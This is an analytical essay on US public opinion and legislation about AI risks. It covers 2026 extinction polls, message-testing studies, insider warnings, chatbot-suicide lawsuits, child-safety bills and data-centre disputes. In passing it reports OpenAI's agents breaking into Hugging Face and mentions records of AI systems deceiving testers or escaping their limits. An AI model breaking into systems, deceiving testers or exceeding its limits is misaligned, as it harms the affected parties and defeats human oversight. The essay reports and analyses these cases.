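The United States took only modest steps to prepare for another pandemic. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on preparedness over about a decade, but Congress provided only a small part of it. A law passed in December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic policy but omitted the independent commission, modelled on the 9/11 Commission, that senators from both parties had wanted. In 2025 the Trump administration left the office almost without staff and cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. Many states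 had already reduced their ability to respond while people were dying of Covid-19. By September 2021, at least 26 had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News.

South Korea responded very differently to a far smaller outbreak of a related virus, MERS, which infected 186 people there and killed 38 in 2015. The government then changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In early 2020, it was testing for COVID-19 on a large scale while the United States was still struggling to start.

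Birkland's definition helps explain the American response to the pandemic. The pandemic arrived quickly but lasted for years, and harmed people everywhere instead of in one place. About three-quarters of the Americans who died were 65 or older, and many died in hospitals and nursing homes that their families could not enter. There was no single scene like a bombed city or an oil-covered beach, and no agreed culprit.

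The bereaved also entered an argument that was already partisan. Kristin Urquiza, whose father Mark died in June 2020, told the Democratic convention that August, "His only preexisting condition was trusting Donald Trump." She had standing as a bereaved daughter, but her accusation gave Republicans a reason to resist her. In Britain, bereaved families pressed a Conservative government for a public inquiry and got one, perhaps because an inquiry left the question of blame open.

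Measures against the virus had victims too, including owners of closed businesses and parents whose children had fallen behind at school. These people could testify to their losses. So could people who believed a vaccine had injured them, and Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican, invited several of them to speak publicly in 2021. By most estimates the vaccines saved millions of lives worldwide, but hardly any vaccinated person could say with confidence that she would otherwise have died.

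## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe move people without victims

Campaigners who warn of an AI catastrophe have to persuade the public without survivors, bereaved relatives or ruined towns. They have partly succeeded. By the end of September 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But a few months earlier, hardly any of the voters who thought AI would probably cause extinction ranked it among their two most important issues.

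### Tests of AI messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose between 18 short messages about AI. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, marked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. Each message therefore appeared about

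1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive and put them fourth.

This method ranks messages without showing how well any of them works. If a message about jobs persuaded 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction persuaded 10, the ranking would be the same as if the extinction message had persuaded nobody. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health's low score was largely due to a single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

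Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. If AI helped someone build and use such a weapon, that would also be a catastrophe, so the results count more against talking about extinction than against talking about catastrophe in general.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect a machine takeover with anything in their own lives. They concede that they inferred this from research on other subjects. The idea about death is the weakest, because 21 laboratories found no effect when they repeated a well-known experiment on reminders of death for the 2022 study *Many Labs 4*.

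Social Change Lab, a protest research group, published a larger British experiment in March 2026. It had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On an index that gave environmental harm a score of 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show that reading about extinction made anyone sign.

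The two studies' rankings match at the bottom but not at the top, partly because the American test had no messages about the environment. Environmental harm might also be a poor focus for a cause that needs support from both American parties. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want the government to make environmental harm a priority in AI policy.

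Both groups of researchers had a stake in the subject. Two of the four people who wrote the American paper work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and a third works for a campaign agency. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where charitable projects seek donors, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The group's founder had worked with the climate protesters Extinction Rebellion, and its funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, so a sceptic might wonder whether bias helped environmental harm rank first. But random assignment and a plan registered in advance limited the room for bias, and the AI safety movement had little reason to want a low score for extinction.

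Some critics think warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. A campaign can apparently warn about both, but the study measured concern, which doesn't always lead to action.

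None of these studies compared a named victim with a statistic, or gave the same words to different speakers. Trippenbach and colleagues offer two hints. In their message test, vivid storytelling did less well than a plain statement of a concrete risk, which fits the large donation experiments. But Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. His parents were also suing the chatbot's maker, so the rise may reflect blame for the company as well as pity for him, and the search data can't show which mattered more.

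### The warnings of September 2026

People inside the AI industry had warned of catastrophe for years. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and later estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%.

A year later the warnings became more urgent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the second week of September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives," as Landymore reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Amodei then published a long essay calling on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. President Trump opposed it because he thought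 it would give China an advantage.

Pollsters started asking about extinction within days. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University published a national poll on 30 September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier poll, of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, appears in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The answers depended heavily on the wording:

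| Poll, 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | They were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | There was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September | It was "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 17% |

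The words "concerned" and "potentially" cover a wide range of views. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still be concerned about it because it would be so terrible. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore includes many people who do not expect AI to kill them, so comparing it with The Argument's 27% does not show that fear almost tripled over the summer.

It is unclear how many minds the September warnings changed. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53%, so opinion had soured before the warnings and then hardly changed. The polls show no sign of a general panic, though a question about daily life could miss a new fear of extinction.

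Americans also worry more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33% in a Quinnipiac poll. This matches the message test, where warnings about weapons of mass destruction scored better. MADD succeeded partly because it could condemn drunk drivers, and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would be equally unsympathetic. An AI system that escapes its developers' control is harder to hate, and the developers may have meant no harm.

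Support for slowing AI down varied with the options offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar preference for slowing development without stopping it, although most people worried that AI models would harm humans on their own initiative.

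Safety rules were far more popular than a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, 81% chose safety and 14% chose innovation, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports. But background checks on gun buyers had about 90% support in 2013 and still failed in the Senate, so this level of support does not mean a law will pass.

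### Concern without priority

The Argument's poll asked about salience as well as fear. While 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves

27% − 25% = 2%

who did both. Among voters who expected extinction, then, about 7% made AI a top issue (2 out of 27). Among everyone else the share was about 5% (4 out of 73). Rounding could move these figures by a few points, but expecting the end of humanity seems to have made remarkably little difference to people's political priorities.

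Some respondents who called AI catastrophe "likely" may not have meant it. Answering a pollster requires no commitment, and few people who truly expected everyone they love to die would rank that threat below the price of groceries. Others may believe they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that people relate to *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on humanity, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

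A third possibility is that the parties had given voters little to choose between on AI. In the Associated Press poll of 24 to 28 September that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about 40% of Americans trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. A voter who is frightened of AI but sees no difference between the candidates on the issue has no reason to let it decide her vote.

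Few people have protested in the streets either. In February 2026, about 300 people came to a London protest held by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk. It was the group's largest protest up to then. Up to a million people marched in New York for a nuclear freeze in 1982, nearly four decades after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown what the marchers feared.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but Republicans did not suffer for it until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. In a small parallel, voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. The Argument's Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make the larger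 danger feel real.

The poll came three months before the September warnings, so AI may have risen up the list since. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters rank an issue low, legislators respond mainly to elites and organised interests, and the AI companies are much better organised than the people who fear them.

### The party gap

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The 17-point gap opened because liberals had become much more worried, while conservatives were about as worried as before.

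The gap also depends on what pollsters ask. The table compares Democrats with Republicans, except where Politico compared people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump, and in the case of the 17-point gap, which is between liberals and conservatives. The figures on regulation come from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), and those on "very serious" risks from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

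| View, in 2026 | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs strict regulation | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Companies should pause development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

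The parties are closest on whether the government should regulate AI and furthest apart on how serious and urgent the problem is. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) likewise found in February and March that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity "almost certain", so the most alarmed people are not concentrated in one party.

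Part of the gap may reflect who is president. In late 2024, under Joe Biden, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, under Trump, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The technology changed a good deal in that time, but that does not explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. People may have been judging the government in charge of AI, or the technology executives who had grown close to Trump. If so, the gap could close or reverse under the next Democratic president. Answers to the question about speed would be especially sensitive to this, because Trump had just rejected a slowdown.

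The parties already differed before September. In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. That question did not single out AI, so the 9-point gap isn't directly comparable with later ones. Still, the earlier gap makes it unlikely that the September warnings alone created the divide.

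Clearer Thinking, a group that runs studies and publishes tools for better reasoning, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. This conflicts less than it seems to with polls showing a 10-point gap between Harris and Trump voters, because a gap that size explains only about 1% of the variation in people's answers, and a modest study could easily miss it. A person's vote is a poor predictor of whether they fear AI, but legislators care about the average primary voter, and a small gap between the parties' voters can grow if party leaders keep taking opposite sides.

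Two days after the November midterms, YouGov (2026) asked Americans, "Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?" That question is too general to show whether the parties have moved further apart on catastrophe. The 17-point gap is a warning sign for anyone who wants AI safety to stay bipartisan. But 44% of conservatives is a large share, and unlike the Republicans who voted against background checks, they have no organisation like the NRA representing them on the other side.

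### Insiders who speak against their own interest

Without victims, campaigners have relied heavily on people who build AI. Such people may be credible because they have something to lose. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded people more when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones. Adam Berinsky similarly found that a false rumour about "death panels" in Barack Obama's health care law lost the most credibility when a Republican, who might have gained from it, denied it.

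Insiders who warn of catastrophe vary in how much they give up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, though not that he is right. An executive's warning is harder to interpret, because a cartel would also want leading companies to agree to hold back. If Amodei's rivals agreed to slow down with him, Anthropic would spend less on competing and might remain among the leaders.

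The public seems to find insiders more credible than this suggests. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may distrust executives who promise benefits but believe them when they admit to dangers, as Walster's participants believed the criminal.

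Opponents have attacked the insiders' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it was frightening the government into rules that would hurt smaller competitors. A month later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. An Anthropic report on hackers who used its model had alarmed Murphy.

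Senators who opposed the Newtown parents criticised the bill and the president, but no prominent figure suggested that the parents stood to profit. Sacks and LeCun could question Anthropic's motives directly because the company sells AI, and there is no sign that either suffered politically or professionally for doing so.

A legislator who wants to dismiss an insider's warning can also cite an equally eminent insider who disagrees. LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, thinks fears of extinction are nonsense. If facts are easier to doubt than personal experience, as Kubin and colleagues found in their experiments, a probability of extinction is even easier to doubt.

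Frances Haugen, the most successful recent whistleblower in American technology, had evidence of harm that had already happened. In 2021, the former Facebook product manager gave Congress internal documents, including the company's own research on how Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Senators from both parties praised her. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led her hearing, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later. Haugen spoke for the victims described in her documents, though she did not know their names.

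AI insiders can also bring documents, such as records of systems deceiving their testers or escaping their limits. The Hugging Face break-in gave them an incident to discuss. Evidence like this could draw attention before anyone dies, as Three Mile Island did. Insiders would also depend less on personal credibility than when they forecast, say, a 20% chance of extinction, because people who don't trust them could still check a leaked test report.

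### Parents who fear for living children

Parents are a second substitute, and there are far more of them. About 63 million Americans live with a child of their own under 18, or

63,000,000 ÷ 435 ≈ 145,000 parents per congressional district.

The same districts had about 60 alcohol-related road deaths each when MADD was growing. Parents live everywhere and vote for both parties, and they can speak before anyone has died.

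Research on messages gives them some encouragement. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, the three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme. People without children ranked the theme second, and people over 65, who vote more than most, responded especially strongly. In the Seismic Foundation's earlier survey of five countries, 52% of parents worried that their children would become friends with an AI, and 69% worried that their children would form a romantic relationship with one.

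Those fears are about chatbots, however. The message test tested messages about children and existential risk separately, so it does not show whether extinction would seem less remote if a mother talked about it. She would probably get less respect than a bereaved mother, because she has only read about the harm she fears, and such speakers were respected least in Kubin and colleagues' experiments.

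Mothers worried about a catastrophe that had not happened have nevertheless had an effect. On 1 November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, organised a one-day strike against nuclear weapons and testing. Women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs, and the organisers claimed that 50,000 took part. Many pushed their children in prams or carried pictures of them. Few if any could say that fallout had already made their own children ill.

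In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned leaders of Women Strike for Peace to ask about Communist influence, a line of attack that other peace campaigners had also faced. Supporters filled the hearing room, some of them with babies, and applauded the witnesses. The hearing embarrassed the committee. A Herblock cartoon in the Washington Post showed a latecomer at the hearing asking which was un-American, women or peace. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave the group part of the credit for the test ban treaty of 1963.

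This is the closest precedent for AI campaigners who have no victims, and it suggests that fearful parents can have some of the protection that bereaved parents have. But the women had advantages that parents worried about AI lack. Fallout was already in children's milk and teeth, and the missile crisis had just frightened the country. The test ban they demanded also required little sacrifice from either party's supporters.

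Opponents of a parents' campaign on AI would have a better reply than the committee had. They could say that executives and activists had frightened parents with science fiction, much as Greta Thunberg's critics said that adults had frightened her. They could also recruit parents to their side, as both sides of the gun debate did, and nearly all the people who run AI companies could mention a child in a speech.

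Some of those parents could speak for an identified victim. A mother whose son has an incurable disease could ask legislators not to slow down research that might find a treatment in time. Her son has a name and a diagnosis, while the children a slowdown might save from a catastrophe may not be in danger at all.

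## People harmed by AI today: bereaved parents, abused teenagers and neighbours of data centres

Some parents who campaign about AI have lost a child and blame a chatbot. They are the best-known victims of present-day AI harm, meaning injury or loss already attributed to AI systems in use. Teenagers whose classmates made fake nude images of them have also been heard in Washington, as have people who live near data centres at town halls across the country. Politicians from both parties have taken up all three causes, but have enacted much less than they have endorsed.

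### Three children and their parents' lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reports that he had spent his last months in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, had thought he was using something like a video game. In October 2024 she sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, and Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

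Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots said, and Google said it had no part in designing or running the service. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, and let most of the case go ahead. That November Character Technologies barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Garcia agreed to settle with both companies in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

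Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died three months before Sewell. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, sued in September 2025, almost a year after Garcia did. The complaint alleges that Juliana became intensely dependent on a Character.AI chatbot called "Hero", which used role-play and affirmation to draw her away from her family. She died less than three months after opening her account.

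Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, but that OpenAI never ended a session or alerted them. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family says those referrals were easy to get past.

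OpenAI also told the court that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass safeguards. This comes close to blaming a child for his own death, and the family's lawyer called the response disturbing. A judge has to consider such arguments however bad they sound, but voters would not have to if a senator made them at a hearing.

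Other families have joined them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge combined the early stages of 13 cases in January 2026. One case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions about her. Adams had never used ChatGPT, so her position resembles that of a pedestrian hit by a drunk driver. A company can try to argue that a user chose its product, but it cannot say that of her.

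The cases are moving slowly. In August the court was still organising the plaintiffs' side, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee. Plaintiffs have kept filing new cases. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that another bereaved mother sued in June. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a case over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

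The central dispute is about cause. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

Some people in a group this large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them. Others may be alive because ChatGPT persuaded them to call for help, but they can rarely be sure. A count of deaths after chatbot conversations therefore can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

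The parents have better evidence than families whose relatives died for lack of an air bag, because they have transcripts that record the product's replies to their child and when it sent them. A jury may find it sufficient that a transcript shows the product behaved badly at a critical moment, even though the transcript cannot prove that the child would have lived if the replies had been different.

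These families are also few. The 13 combined cases come to

13 ÷ 435 ≈ 0.03 per congressional district,

or one for every 33 districts. Even if the true number were ten times as high, most members of Congress would have no such family among their constituents. Their interest in chatbots is hard to explain by damage at home, and in this respect the chatbot bills resemble Megan's Law more than they resemble the laws on opioids.

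### Chatbot bills in Congress

On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother identified as Jane Doe testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. OpenAI unveiled new safety features for teenagers that week, according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, which suggests that companies may have been trying to ward off regulation.

Six weeks later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which 17 other senators from both parties co-sponsored. It would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and require chatbot companies to check users' ages more reliably than by asking for a date of birth. A company whose chatbot engaged a minor in sexual conversation or encouraged self-harm could face criminal fines. Nhando puts the maximum at $250,000 per offence, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, puts it at $100,000.

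Bereaved parents watched the Senate Judiciary Committee approve the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reports a 22 to 0 vote and quotes Hawley's complaint about a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry."

By then the parents were already worried about a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, had just introduced. It would let teenagers use chatbots with a parent's consent and give parents "family accounts" to supervise them. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) published a letter in which the Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, backed the GUARD Act over proposals with only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing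 to support." They did not name the CHATBOT Act, but OpenAI had welcomed that bill's approach.

The two bills differ most in how they handle a child who lies about his age. The CHATBOT Act doesn't require age checks, because its sponsors regard them as a threat to privacy, so its protections mainly reach users the company already knows are children. Nhando pointed out in May that neither bill would have obliged OpenAI to act on any of Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages. The CHATBOT Act changed before its committee vote in August, and according to Cruz, it would now require companies to refer a suicidal child to crisis services and tell the parent, if the child's account was linked to a family account.

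That vote took place on 5 August in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Parents in the front row held photographs of their children. Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026) describes how Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked them to stand, and they called out the children's names. The committee approved three bills on children and AI, along with the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists supporters of the CHATBOT Act who rarely agree, including the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump.

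Bills can lose important parts on the way to such agreement. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), EPIC welcomed the bill's progress but regretted that the committee had removed the provision allowing individuals to sue. According to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026), the bill on AI toys would mostly order a study and an action plan.

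| Federal bill | Main sponsors | What it would do about AI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Ban companion chatbots for minors, require age checks | Senate committee 22–0, not law |
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Parental consent and family accounts | Senate committee unanimous, not law |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey (D) | Ban advertising to minors in chatbots, limit stored conversations | Senate committee voice vote, not law |
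| Children's AI Toy Safety Act | Duckworth (D) | Order a study of AI toys | Senate committee voice vote, not law |
| Companion chatbot bill | Kim (D), Husted (R) | Parental safeguards, no romantic chat with minors | Introduced in July, not law |
| KIDS Act | Guthrie (R), with a compromise by Pallone (D) | Parental controls for chatbots, among much else | House 267–117, not law |

Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. Curtis's office says Cruz included several of the bill's ideas in the CHATBOT Act.

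Hardly anyone in Congress has voted in committee against the bills these parents support, but the parents cannot make John Thune, the Republican majority leader, schedule a vote in the full Senate. Hawley demanded one from him after the GUARD Act left committee. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that in mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, as the Kids Online Safety Act did two years earlier.

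### State laws and state lawsuits

Parents have won more in the states. Garcia supported California's SB 243, written by Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator. An early version passed the state senate by 28 votes to 4, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. The final version passed the senate by 33 to 3 and the assembly by 59 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

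The law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user might think otherwise. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know are minors to take a break. They also need a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept most companion chatbots away from children, because he thought it might amount to a ban.

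Montoya had a harder time in Colorado, where she campaigned against a chatbot safety bill, HB 26-1263. She testified alongside Lori Schott, who also attended the California trial of Meta and YouTube. Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, an account by another witness on their side, calls the bill "worse than doing nothing." The Colorado Senate passed it by 24 to 11 and sent it to the Democratic governor, Jared Polis. Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* alleges that Google's lobbyists wrote the bill. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, but McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, also reports that companies have tried to word state rules to exempt some of their main products.

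Two dozen Colorado senators voted against the wishes of a mother whose daughter had died in their state. They could describe the vote as one for child safety, so probably few of them feared looking cruel.

Republican officials have been especially active in court. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately but with shared lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Seven are Republicans and one, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat. Florida, whose attorney general is also a Republican, had sued in June. The suits' main claim is that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. A state can try to prove that without first proving that ChatGPT caused a particular child's death, so causation, which is disputed in the parents' own cases, matters less here.

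### Teenagers in AI-made intimate images

Elliston Berry was 14 and living in Aledo, Texas, in October 2023 when a classmate used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of her and several friends into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. She and her mother, Anna McAdams, tried for months to have the images taken down, but Snapchat removed them only after Ted Cruz's office intervened.

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wrote the Take It Down Act with cases like hers in mind. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made, with up to three years in prison if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, with two Republicans opposed. President Trump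 signed it on 19 May 2025. The First Lady, Melania Trump, had campaigned for it and brought Berry to the president's address to Congress.

No AI law has had stronger support in Congress. Berry was a blameless child, and unlike Adam Raine or Cari Lightner, she could speak for herself. Nobody seriously denied that the images existed or that they had hurt her. The law punishes people whom no voter wants to defend, and the largest platforms, including Meta and Snap, endorsed it. Its remedy also fits the harm, because a 48-hour deadline would have spared Berry months of waiting.

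Critics focused on the two-day deadline for checking complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would respond by deleting whatever anyone complained about, including news and lawful pornography. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of such abuse and had sought a criminal law for years, also opposed the removal rule as open to misuse. Trump strengthened the critics' case when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was. But very few legislators wanted to justify voting against the bill to a teenager in the gallery.

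The next bill has moved more slowly. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, again without objection, after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real women and some children. The act would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. Mollenkamp found that the House had still not taken it up in mid-November, when Paris Hilton, who has campaigned on the subject, joined a press conference to demand a vote.

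Many more teenagers have suffered this harm than have spoken about it. When Thorn, a child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, about 6% said that someone had made a fake nude of them. There are roughly 34 million people of that age in the country, so if the survey is right the total is about

34,000,000 × 0.06 ÷ 435 ≈ 4,700 victims per congressional district.

Berry is one of a handful of victims whose names the public knows. A teenager who comes forward gives strangers a reason to look for the images, and most presumably decide it isn't worth it. A harm can therefore have many identified victims but few who will speak publicly about it.

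### Neighbours of data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a city. People who live nearby complain about noise, lost farmland, water and bills. Beverly Morris, a retiree in Mansfield, Georgia, says sediment clogged her well after Meta began building a data centre a few hundred yards from her house. Meta says a groundwater study found no sign that the construction was responsible. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without air permits near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The company and county officials said temporary turbines did not need permits.

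The effect on electricity bills is also disputed. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's charges for reserve power to data centres. That is about $140 per person served, although businesses pay part of it. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. That study covered the years to 2024, before much of the present building boom, so both findings could be right.

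Local opponents blocked $18 billion of data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs. News stories often combine the two figures and report that opponents have stopped $64 billion of projects. The company, which drew on news reports, petitions and other public records, also counted 142 local opposition groups in 24 states. It found that 55% of the elected officials who opposed projects in affected districts were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. For the three months after March 2025 alone, it put blocked and delayed projects at $98 billion.

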